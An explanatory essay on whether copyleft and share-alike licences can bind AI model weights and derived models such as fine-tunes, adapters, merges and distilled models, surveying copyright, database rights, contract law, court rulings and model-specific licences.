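# Copyleft for AI models: can share-alike licensing bind model weights?

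## How copyleft works and what it needs from the law

Copyleft, also called share-alike or reciprocal licensing, is a way of licensing a copyrighted work. The owner lets anyone use, copy and change the work, on condition that whoever distributes a changed version does so under the same licence. Hatta (2026) recounts in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the programmer Richard Stallman devised the method in the 1980s so that everyone who received a program would also receive what they needed to study and modify it. Its best-known form, the GNU General Public License (GPL), dates from 1989. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0, lets anyone turn the work into a closed product, usually as long as they keep the notices.

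AI developers now publish their work under software licences or licences modelled on them. They mainly publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whatever its licence. A developer who releases weights may want some assurance, of the kind the GPL gives programmers, that improved versions will stay open too. Whether the law provides this assurance depends on what makes copyleft legally enforceable.

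### A permission with a condition

Without the owner's permission, nobody may copy a protected work, distribute it, or make a derivative work (a new work based on the old one). Moglen (2001), then general counsel of the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, argued that this power to exclude everyone implies an equally large power to give permission subject to terms. On this account, users must comply with the licence because they have no other right to copy, distribute or adapt the work, whether or not they promised anything.

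The current text, the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), follows this logic closely. Nobody has to accept the licence to receive or run a copy of the program. But nothing else gives permission to modify the program or pass it on, so anyone who does either accepts the terms. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the permission automatically, and further copying infringes copyright. A first-time violator who fixes the violation within 30 days of the copyright owner's notice gets the licence back permanently. People who received copies from a violator keep their rights in any case, because each recipient gets a licence directly from the original owners.

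The duty to share begins when someone "conveys" the work, which means enabling other people to make or receive copies. A company may therefore modify a GPL program and use it internally without ever sharing the result. It may also give the program to a contractor who works on it or runs it exclusively for the company. Once the company conveys a modified version, it must license "the entire work, as a whole" under the GPL. This requirement doesn't cover separate and independent programs that are merely stored on the same disk.

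Copyleft also requires distributors to supply the source code. Most programs reach users as object code, which a machine can run but a person can hardly edit. The Free Software Foundation defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and anyone who conveys object code must provide everything needed to generate, install, run and modify it, including scripts. Hatta regards this link between source and object code, more than the share-alike clause, as the core of copyleft. The link depends on a reliable way to produce object code from source, and people disagree about what would count as source for a trained model.

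The GPL's duty to share source depends on handing over copies, so running a modified program as an online service does not trigger it. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* gives the example of a developer who improves a free program and runs it on a public server without ever releasing a copy, so the original author never sees the changes. Section 13 of the *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (AGPL) closes this gap by requiring anyone who modifies the program to offer the modified source, at no charge, to every user who interacts with it over a network. A firm that runs the program unmodified has no duty under this section. The AGPL matters for AI because many people use models through a hosted service and never hold a copy. However, the GNU Project acknowledges that having the source gives users no control over what happens on someone else's server, and it sees no sensible licence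 condition that would.

The usual copyleft licence for text, images and other content is Creative Commons BY-SA, which Wikipedia uses. Under Creative Commons' *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International*, people who remix, transform or build upon the material must credit the creator and distribute their contributions under the same licence. The licence does not require them to supply source. According to a Creative Commons primer on AI training, the share-alike condition applies only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. This trigger resembles the GPL's.

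### Conditions and promises

For a long time, almost nobody tested this mechanism in court. Moglen wrote in 2001 that he had enforced the GPL dozens of times in about ten years without needing a judge. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about model train software, the U.S. Federal Circuit issued an important ruling on whether such terms are enforceable under copyright law.

Robert Jacobsen managed a group of volunteers who wrote DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips inside model locomotives. They gave it away under the Artistic License, an early open source licence. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing product that contained files from DecoderPro, but without the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the licence or any description of the company's changes. Jacobsen sued for copyright infringement and asked for an injunction. The trial court refused because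 it considered the licence so broad that ignoring the attribution terms was at most a breach of contract.

The appeal depended on whether the licence terms were conditions or covenants. A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who breaks it is copying without a licence and infringes copyright. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission, and a user who breaks it keeps the licence and can be sued only for breach of contract. The Federal Circuit found conditions here, largely because the Artistic License used the word "conditions" for its terms and granted the rights to copy and modify "provided that" the user did certain things. The judges also rejected the argument that an owner who charges nothing has no economic interest to protect. Attribution brought visitors and new collaborators to Jacobsen's project. They wrote that such terms might mean little if courts could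 not enforce them by injunction, because their value is so hard to express in money.

Stanford CIS (2008), the law school centre that had represented Creative Commons and others as friends of the court, thought the ruling strengthened all public licences that spell out their conditions. That seems right, although the ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Artistic License is weaker than the GPL, and it made publishing one's changes only one of four options. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether Jacobsen should have an injunction. Most importantly for AI, nobody disputed that Jacobsen owned a valid copyright in the files, and a developer who sues over model weights cannot count on the defendant conceding that.

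Free software advocates often summarise Moglen's position by saying that the GPL is a licence and not a contract. Other lawyers disagree. The legal blog TechnoLlama's *A licence or a contract* calls the distinction artificial, and Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, describe copyleft as "a cascade of contractual arrangements" that works because copyright backs it. The disagreement rarely matters for ordinary software, because the owner can usually claim both copyright infringement and breach of contract. It matters much more if model weights turn out not to be protected by copyright. An owner can enforce copyright against anyone who copies the work, but a contract usually binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the file from a third party may have agreed to nothing. The GPL infers agreement from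 copying, but that inference is unsafe without copyright because it assumes the person needed permission to copy.

### Uses that need no permission

People have to meet a licence's conditions only if they need the permission it gives. Copyright law everywhere allows some uses without permission. In the United States the main rule is fair use, under which courts weigh factors such as the purpose of a use and its effect on the market for the original. The European Union has a list of specific exceptions, two of which cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts and data to find patterns and other information. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research,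 and owners cannot opt out of it.

Copyleft licences include these limits in their terms. Szkalej and Senftleben point to a clause in BY-SA under which the licence does not apply where an exception covers the use. The Free Software Foundation wrote the same limit into the GPL's definitions. The GPL applies to "any copyrightable work", and it defines modifying a work as copying from it or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", so copying that requires no permission is outside the licence.

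Suppose a company in the EU trains a model on BY-SA articles whose authors have not reserved their rights. If Article 4 covers the training, the company does not need the licence, so the share-alike condition does not apply to that copying. According to Szkalej and Senftleben, the authors could instead reserve their rights under Article 4 and then license training on share-alike terms, which might include a duty to release the trained model. EU law allows this, but it fits poorly with licences whose drafters meant to leave statutory freedoms intact. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance*, announced in September 2026, still recommends the most flexible licence that meets a creator's goals. It warns that a stricter one may hold back human readers without stopping AI developers, since much of what those developers do may need no licence.

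It is still unsettled how much AI training these rules cover. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) notes that training can involve copying without being inherently infringing, and that whether it infringes varies by country. Two American trial courts had accepted fair use arguments by July 2025, when Verfassungsblog (2025) described a continuing debate in Europe over whether the mining exceptions extend to generative models. The EU's Court of Justice is now considering that question in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a press publisher's case about Google's chatbot. According to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), the judges must decide whether training a language model reproduces the works it learns from and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026, and the case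 is still under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

### What a model release contains

A program under the GPL is mostly one kind of thing in law, while a model release combines several. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* lists weights, training data, deployment code and documentation. The code and documentation are ordinary copyright works. The training data, if the developer publishes it at all, consists largely of other people's works. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects the weights, and Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data". A GPL notice on a model's download page may therefore bind people who reuse the code but not those who take only the weights.

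People who build on a released model have several ways of doing so, and they differ in how much of the original they copy:

- A fine-tune is a model that someone makes by training an existing model further, typically on a smaller and more specialised dataset.
- An adapter is a small separate file of learned changes that a user applies to the base model's weights.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one, for example by averaging them.
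- Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs or internal signals, without copying its weights.

### Two routes to the weights

Most large language models learn from web text, which includes BY-SA articles and GPL code. Szkalej and Senftleben examined under EU law whether a model trained on such material must carry the same licence, and found the argument for this weak in most cases. Developers do copy works when they assemble and process a training set. But the finished model operates independently of that set, and on the usual view it holds only data points and vectors derived from the works, with none of their protected expression. If so, a developer who distributes the model does not distribute the works, and so does not trigger the share-alike condition.

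There is an exception for memorisation, where a model stores pieces of its training data closely enough to reproduce them. Under European case law, even an eleven-word extract can be enough if it reflects the author's own creative choices. Szkalej and Senftleben add that a judge might require the developer to prove that the model contains no such extracts. But writing in June 2024, when there was no established case law, they thought this too uncertain a basis for routine enforcement. Memorisation is also hard to prove. According to Creative Commons, the only way at present to know that a model has memorised a work is to find outputs that are substantially similar to it. Creative Commons still tells cautious developers that they can comply with BY-SA by sharing the model under the same licence, but warns that this probably goes further than the law requires.

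The other route is for a developer to put a copyleft licence on the weights themselves, expecting it to bind the fine-tunes, merges and other models that people make from them. The legal difficulty is almost the reverse of the one with training data, where a Wikipedia article plainly has copyright protection but it is unclear whether any of the article survives in a model trained on it. Someone who makes a fine-tune or a merge has plainly copied the original weights, but it is unclear whether anyone has a right in them. Adapters and distilled models are harder still, because an adapter can circulate without the base model and a distilled model need not contain any of the base model's weights.

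For copyleft to bind a model that someone has made from another model, four premises have to hold:

1. Someone holds a right in the original weights, or has a contract over them with the person who made the new model.
2. The text of the licence covers the new model.
3. What that person does with the new model triggers the duty to share.
4. The licensor can discover a breach, prove it and obtain a remedy.

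The argument fails if any one of its premises fails. A company that fine-tunes a GPL model and offers it only through a website avoids the share-alike obligation because the third premise isn't met, even if a court accepted the others. The first and fourth premises are also connected. In *Jacobsen*, both sides admitted to the Federal Circuit that there might be no way to calculate damages for breach of contract. A licensor with a contract but no copyright could win such a case and still recover very little.

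## Whether anyone holds rights in model weights

Two groups might hold rights in a model's weights. The developer who trained the model may claim the weights as its own work, and people whose works were used to train it may claim that the weights contain those works.

### The developer's copyright claim

Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that American copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights, because it requires a human author. The Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its elements, and it will often refuse to register material that someone obtained just by typing a prompt. It compares the prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. Researchers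 choose the data and the method, and a partly random process then sets billions of weights. To give a model a particular political outlook, for example, researchers collect texts that express it and update the weights until the outputs shift. They don't decide the value of individual weights, so their influence is at least as remote as that of someone writing a prompt.

Their other objection is that weights are functional. American copyright excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation, and a weight is set to a particular number only because that number makes the model work. Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* comes to a similar conclusion under EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a component isn't original if its technical function dictates its expression, and each weight is an instruction that can only take the form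 of a number.

Developers can reply that they make many creative choices when they select data and design the training. Copyright protects photographs even though photographers don't place each pixel. But a photographer can see roughly what the picture will look like, while a developer can't foresee the weights and usually can't interpret them afterwards. Wolters Kluwer accepts that one could argue for authorship based on high-level control over training, but considers it debatable whether this control is a close enough cause of the result.

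A stronger argument for protection compares weights with object code, the compiled form of a program. A US appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying object code infringes copyright even though people can't read the code. The French open-source consultancy inno3 calls the weights of a model built into software "functionally equivalent to object code", because they determine what the program does. However, copyright protects object code because a programmer wrote the source code it was compiled from, not because of what it does. Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison for this reason. Training code isn't the source of the weights in the same sense, since the same code produces quite different weights from different data. If the weights translate anything, they translate the data, most of which belongs to other people, so the comparison helps those people more than the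 developer.

A developer might also claim copyright in its selection of the data. US law protects an original selection or arrangement of material, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping whatever is available and filtering it automatically is creative enough. Even a carefully chosen dataset wouldn't help much, because a model doesn't necessarily learn from the dataset as a whole, and the selection may leave no recognisable trace in the weights. They also consider whether a developer could make a model memorise text that the developer owns, so that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. They think developers are unlikely to try this in court, because it would support authors' argument against AI companies.

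The question is formally still open. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights by mid-2026. Both describe protection as unlikely. Meta nevertheless acted as though it had a copyright in 2023, when it sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests. A developer usually has copyright in the code it releases for running the model, but users can load the same weights with other software.

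### Rights outside copyright

In the EU, a developer might be able to use the database right instead. A 1996 directive gives this right to people and companies based in the EU who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. For 15 years they can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it.

The contents of a database must be independent items, methodically arranged and individually accessible. Anyone can look up a single weight in the file, but the number means nothing to a human reader. Wolters Kluwer still thinks weights could qualify, because the Court of Justice reads the definition broadly. The court has accepted a topographical map as a database, and it considers the items' value to anyone interested in them, not just to a typical user.

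The investment requirement is harder to meet. The Court of Justice counts money spent on finding and collecting existing material, but not money spent on creating it. Developers spend most of their money on training, which produces new numbers. A Wolters Kluwer post suggests that the weights may represent information that already existed in the data. This seems strained, since one could describe almost any calculated result that way. The post also suggests that training structures the data, so its cost counts as investment in presentation. That is more plausible, but "presentation" is an odd word for it when nobody can read the data in the weights.

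If the database right applied, it would help copyleft considerably. Someone who distributed a fine-tune containing a substantial part of the original weights would be reusing the database, so the owner could sue people who had never agreed to the licence. However, a developer in Paris could hold this right while one in California or Beijing could not.

British law has an unusual rule for works that a computer generates without a human author. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work. A model developer fits this description fairly well, though a court would still have to accept a file of numbers as an original literary work. The UK government proposed in March 2026 to remove this protection, so relying on it for a licence would be unwise.

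In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected a model's structure and parameters under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model that turns users' images into comic-style pictures, and a competing app offered a similar effect using a very similar model. The court treated Douyin's model as a competitive advantage earned through investment. A copyleft developer would have a harder case, because it invites everyone to copy the weights. It would have to persuade a court that ignoring the share-alike condition is itself unfair competition.

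American developers protect their weights mainly through trade secrets and contracts, according to Chambers. A developer who publishes the weights gives up trade secret protection and is left with only the contract.

### What a contract can do without copyright

Suppose A releases a model's weights under a share-alike licence. B fine-tunes the model and posts the result under the permissive MIT licence. C downloads B's model, improves it and sells it as a closed product.

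If A has copyright in the weights, A can act against both B and C. B needed permission to distribute a modified copy and lost it by breaking the condition. B couldn't give C any rights in A's weights that B didn't have. C is therefore infringing A's copyright unless C follows A's terms, even if C relied on the MIT notice in good faith. As Chambers notes, intent and knowledge don't affect liability for copyright infringement in the United States, though they can affect the remedy.

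If A has only a contract, A can probably sue only B, because C never promised A anything. B may be a student or a small company with no money to pay damages, while C profits from the model. According to Henderson and Lemley, courts have sometimes enforced terms that bind later owners of an object or a piece of software. But courts generally dislike such restrictions, and if nobody owns the weights, there may be no property to attach them to.

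A might not even have a contract with B. American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, and people who download Llama from its official repository must accept Meta's terms this way. But others regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and users of those copies may not have to agree to anything. Copyleft makes this problem worse because it encourages people to pass the model on. Henderson and Lemley conclude that open-weight licences probably lack what makes open source terms enforceable, the threat to withdraw a copyright permission.

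Federal law may also block A's claim against B. US contract law is state law, and the Copyright Act preempts (overrides) state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts therefore ask whether a contract claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it.

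The Second Circuit is stricter. In 2022 it rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the judges held that its contract claim sought control over copying and derivative use, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley point out that preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to create a right that Congress decided not to give it.

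A California judge, William Alsup, used a broader argument in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X had sued a company that scraped and sold public posts from its platform. Alsup found that X's standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted. He distinguished these terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties.

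Both arguments could defeat a share-alike clause for weights, because it controls copying and modified versions and applies on standard terms to everyone. But even strict courts have tended to uphold contracts that include a promise to pay, and sharing one's improvements is arguably a payment in kind. There is some support for this in *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, where a federal judge in California found in 2022 that copyright law didn't preempt a contract claim for source code under the GPL, because the duty to supply source was a separate promise, beyond what copyright law requires. A might therefore win against B in some American courts and lose in others, but a win would still not bind C.

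### When weights contain other people's works

People who write GPL code or BY-SA articles don't have this ownership problem, but they have to show that their works are still present in the weights. Courts in London and Munich ruled on this issue within about a week of each other in November 2025 and reached different results.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency argued that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it couldn't show that the training happened in the UK. The High Court accepted that a copy can be intangible, but held that the weights were not a copy of the photographs because they had never contained or stored them. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal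 in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that fixing them in the weights was reproduction under copyright law, and that the exceptions for text and data mining didn't cover it. The judgment was open to appeal. GEMA has since won another case in Munich, against the music generator Suno.

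The London and Munich rulings are less contradictory than they look. Getty argued only that making the weights had involved copying its photographs, not that the weights contained them. GEMA argued that the model contained the lyrics, and could demonstrate it. A court could therefore consistently hold that weights are a copy only of the works a model has memorised. The EU's highest court may not settle this soon. Its adviser's opinion in the *Like Company* case suggests that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but a chatbot's answers are a separate issue from its weights.

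Michael Bommarito tests how far this reasoning goes in *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum. He built a small language model, with 5 million parameters, that memorises and outputs the source code of Linux kernel 1.0, released under the GPL in 1994. He published the weights under the MIT licence. He considers the model merely a compressed version of the kernel, and asks whether someone could change a GPL program's licence by dropping 5% of its files and compressing the rest.

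The MIT label seems invalid, because the model contains the program in a recoverable form and distributing it is much like distributing a compressed archive. The mining exceptions wouldn't help, since they allow copying for analysis but not distributing copies. Most models, however, are very different from this one. Henderson and Lemley cite a GitHub study of its coding assistant Copilot, which found that in its early days the tool recited training code about once every ten weeks per user. They add that under US law a model is a derivative work only if it is substantially similar to a particular original, which they expect to be rare. A court would have to decide where between Copilot and Bommarito's model the share-alike duty begins, and whether a few memorised functions oblige a developer to release a whole model that learned from millions of other works.

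### Share-alike terms on training data

Share-alike terms on training data have little basis for binding a model that has not memorised that data. Szkalej and Senftleben trace this to BY-SA's term "adapted material", which covers only modifications that still contain protected parts of the original and that required the owner's permission. A typical model contains no such parts, and the EU's text and data mining exceptions may remove the need for permission. The law firm Cooley is more cautious in *Unlocking the Weights*, its guidance for companies, and says that the answer depends on the facts of each case.

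The training dataset is a better target. Someone who publishes a curated dataset containing BY-SA works is distributing those works and has to pass on the share-alike terms. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that if the publisher fails to do so, developers who train on the dataset might no longer have the lawful access that the EU exceptions require. This gives authors some leverage over training, though it doesn't place the model under BY-SA.

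Some developers avoid share-alike data. The Dutch project behind *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) excluded it because they assumed that a language model could be a derivative work, and a duty to release the model under the same terms could be undesirable for commercial use. However, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) argue in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that Creative Commons licences expressly permit training unless another of their terms restricts it. An uncertain share-alike duty can therefore lead cautious developers to avoid open material without causing others to release their models.

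The outcome in the United States depends largely on fair use. In the two 2025 rulings that favoured AI companies, judges accepted training on books as transformative. One held that Anthropic could train on lawfully acquired books but not keep a library of pirated ones. This distinction doesn't help most copyleft authors, because they publish their work for anyone to download. In the other case, against Meta, the judge suggested that authors might win by showing that AI output was flooding their market.

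In September 2026 the Third Circuit, an appeals court, held that the AI developer ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a competing search tool on them. Until then, the leading rulings had come from trial courts. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect parties in pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling should help a copyleft author most against a company that trains on a program to replace it, and less against the developer of a general-purpose model.

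Even if a fair use defence failed, the existing licences would not necessarily bind the model. The GPL permits private copying and modification, so a developer could rely on the licence for the training and have no obligations under it when releasing the model, as long as the model contained none of the code. To cover such a model, a licence would need to permit training only on the condition that the developer opens the model.

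*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which would extend the obligations on open source code to generative models trained on it. The licence would treat the models as derivative works and require their developers to make the architecture and training data freely available, according to The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*. Shanklin and colleagues expect it to give programmers more control over how AI companies use their code, and to discourage companies from calling models open when they aren't. They also accept that open models are easier to misuse, and think regulation would need to accompany the licence.

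Under current US law, the licence would work only if training on protected code is not fair use. The DropTimes reports that the licence's designers acknowledge this limit. In the EU, programmers would also have to opt out of the general text and data mining exception. Even then, many developers couldn't comply, because they don't own most of their training data and have no right to publish it. They would probably leave the licensed code out, as the GPT-NL team did with share-alike text.

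A developer who accepted the licence would be bound by it, but people who later downloaded the model might not be. Szkalej and Senftleben suggest a chain of contracts in which each recipient has to impose the share-alike terms on the next. If one recipient posts the model without them, everyone who downloads that copy is in C's position. The programmers could then sue only the person who broke the chain, unless the weights contained some of their code.

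## What share-alike clauses in model licences cover

Even if a court holds that a model's licence binds everyone who receives the weights, the developer can enforce only the duties that the licence spells out. The GPL's drafters wrote its duties for programs.

### The GPL applied to weights

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* that someone who receives a model under the GPL can make a closed product from it without breaking the licence. The GPL's duties depend on the terms "source code" and "object code". It is unclear which of these a weights file is, because nobody writes it by hand and no compiler produces it from readable text. Duan and colleagues therefore interpret "source code" broadly enough to include weights. Under a stricter interpretation, even fewer of the GPL's duties would apply.

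Even on the generous reading, a company that offers a model only through a website or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests) doesn't convey a copy, so it has no duty to share. The GPL also doesn't cover a program's output unless the output itself contains protected material from the program. A company can therefore sell what a GPL model generates, or train another model on it, without having to share anything.

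Duan and colleagues built MG Analyzer, a tool that encodes licence terms as logical rules and applies them to a description of how someone made and released a model. In one example, a company combines PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL, with CKIP-Transformers, a Chinese one under the GPL, and sells access to the result. The tool placed the combined model under the AGPL and reported a duty to disclose source for both parts. It reported no such duty when the company sold generated text instead. It also reported none when the company hosted PhoBERT unchanged, because the AGPL's network clause applies only to modified versions.

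The researchers wrote the rules that produced these results, so the results reflect one careful reading, and a court might rule differently. The claim about closing a GPL model is also too broad. If a company fine-tunes the model and lets customers download the result, it conveys a modified copy. Weights can count as source, the preferred form for making modifications, because people modify models by training the weights further. If the licence binds at all, keeping such a fine-tune closed would break it.

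Permissive licences avoid most of these problems because they require so little. The open source lawyer Richard Fontana told TechTarget that applying their terms to models is "fairly straightforward". A copyleft licence has to define which new models count as versions of the old one, and there are many more candidates than with software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* lists models distilled from outputs, agent systems that coordinate several models, and even in-context learning, where a user steers a model with examples in the prompt.

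### Licences written for models

The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0*, a copyleft licence, addresses several of these gaps in its definitions. It defines a "model" to include weights, biases and "any byproducts of a training or pretraining process", and its definition of modifying software includes training a model or combining it with another. Anyone who passes on a copy must supply the source, and anyone who modifies a model and offers it over a network must give users a way to obtain the modified version. The licence claims no rights over outputs. Its rules are "both obligations under that agreement and conditions to your license", so a developer could try to sue for breach of contract as well as copyright infringement.

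The share-alike clause has a weakness because it lets people release their modifications under the same licence or "another license that allows everything this license allows", which arguably includes a permissive licence such as Apache-2.0. Publishing a fine-tune under Apache-2.0 doesn't remove the share-alike terms from the original weights inside it, because nobody may change the licence of the original. But an adapter contains none of the original weights, so the next developer might be able to make an Apache-2.0 adapter proprietary.

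Duan's group at the National University of Singapore drafted ModelGo, a family of licences with options that developers can combine as they do with Creative Commons. The share-alike option requires people who distribute a derivative to keep it "Open Source to the public" under the same licence. An earlier version of this option also covered hosted services. When Duan and colleagues tested that version with MG Analyzer, selling access to an unmodified model triggered the duty to disclose source, but not under the AGPL.

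Other model licences also bind later recipients, but they pass on restrictions. OpenRAIL-M, adapted from Apache-2.0, contains a use-restriction clause, which forbids certain uses and which developers must pass on with the model. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), anyone who distributes a model derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 must follow Meta's rules on naming, attribution and acceptable use, and Google's terms for Gemma 2 are similar. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that very large platforms need separate permission from Meta to use Llama 3.1.

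None of these terms requires anyone to publish a modified model. A company can fine-tune Llama 3.1 and sell the result as a closed product if it follows Meta's rules. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) therefore classifies use-restriction licences separately from copyleft licences. Use-restriction licences also conflict with the GPL, which forbids distributors from adding restrictions.

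The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW is a permissive model licence, and its version 1.1 appeared on 28 May 2026. It can cover a model's weights, code, documentation and data together, but according to LexBlog, developers don't have to release all of them. The project's census, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), found 48 groups of models under the licence from 12 publishers. NVIDIA published 30 of them, and the others included Arcee AI's Trinity models and Poolside's Laguna 2.1 coding models. Mistral 7B and most of the Qwen2.5 models used in *The Truth Was Never Gone* are under Apache-2.0. None of the licences for these well-known families has a share-alike term that requires developers to open improved models.

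### Fine-tunes, merges and hosted services

Duan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, mapped how models on the sharing site Hugging Face depend on one another. Fine-tunes made up 50% of these links, adapters 33% and merges 4%. Another 10% were quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely. The table shows whether three copyleft licences, on a plain reading, would require someone to share what they have made.

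| What someone does | GPLv3 | AGPLv3 | Fair AI Public License 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a full fine-tune | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes an adapter alone | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Publishes a merge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes a model distilled from outputs | No | No | Probably not |
| Hosts a fine-tune as a service | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hosts the original as a service | No | No | No |

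Full fine-tunes and merges are the easiest cases, since both are modified copies. Duan and colleagues don't treat a merge made by averaging two models as an "aggregate", the GPL's term for independent works merely stored together, because nobody can separate the models again.

The practical problem with merging models is licence compatibility. The GPL and the AGPL allow people to combine works under the two licences. But nobody could lawfully distribute a merge of a GPL model and a Llama model, because Meta's licence would require passing on Meta's restrictions, which the GPL would forbid.

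Even the AGPL and the Fair AI licence leave a wide gap for hosted models, because a host can run the original weights and change the model's behaviour with a long set of hidden instructions. The host may then be offering a very different product without having modified anything as the licence defines modification.

### Adapters

Many adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation. The developer leaves a matrix of the model's weights, W, as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The adapted model then uses

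W' = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. The adapter file contains B and A and none of W.

Someone who publishes only B and A distributes nothing from W, so the GPL probably doesn't cover the adapter file. The licensor could reply that the developer needed W to train the adapter and that the adapter is useless without it. Programmers have had a similar argument about software that loads a GPL library while running, and Hatta notes that they never cleanly resolved it. A user who adds BA to W makes a modified copy, but the GPL lets people do that privately.

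A company could therefore sell a closed adapter and tell its customers to download the GPL base model themselves. If it shipped W' instead, it would have to license the whole file under the GPL, even though the two products behave identically. Developers of full fine-tunes could try the same by publishing only the difference from the original weights. The Fair AI licence handles adapters better because it counts training as modification and the byproducts of training as a model.

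### Distillation

Because distillation copies no weights, a licence that depends on copying can't cover the new model. The ModelGo drafters tried to cover such models with a draft definition of derivatives that included any model developed by "transferring patterns of weights, parameters, activations and/or Output" to achieve similar behaviour. They submitted their licences to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves licences that meet its Open Source Definition.

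In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, participants disagreed about whether a clause like this breaks the Open Source Definition. Point 6 bans discrimination against fields of use, and those who addressed it saw little difficulty. Point 9 bans restrictions on other software. The participant who raised the issue compared the clause to a graphics program's licence that imposed conditions on every image made with the program, which nobody would accept as open source. Another replied that the clause is much narrower, because it applies only to people who accepted the licence, used the model to build a similar one and then distributed the new model.

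The reply deals with ordinary outputs but doesn't explain why a licensor should control a new model that copies nothing. But point 9, read literally, covers software distributed with the licensed program, so it is an awkward basis for objecting to a clause about distilled models.

Even the participant who defended the clause thought it could bind only people who had received the model and its licence. Someone who collects answers through an API or from public web pages may never have seen or agreed to the licence. Proving that a particular small model came from a particular large one would also be expensive. A developer could therefore distil a copyleft model through somebody else's hosted service.

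Duan and colleagues describe a case where the boundary is uncertain. SmolLM-360M-Instruct, a small model under Apache-2.0, was trained partly on conversations that Llama 3.1 had generated. This could count as distillation, in which case Meta's terms would apply, but one could also argue that nobody used Llama itself in the training. The published descriptions of the model and the conversations mention none of Meta's use restrictions.

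In the OSI's formal review, the lawyer Pamela Chestek objected that conditions on output are unworkable and violate point 9 whenever the output isn't a derivative work. Chestek thought the reference to similar behaviour made the clause worse, because a model that behaves like another is very unlikely to be a derivative work. Piana (2025), in *ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0*, agreed and was willing to discuss only copying the same expression or, under the EU database right, the same data.

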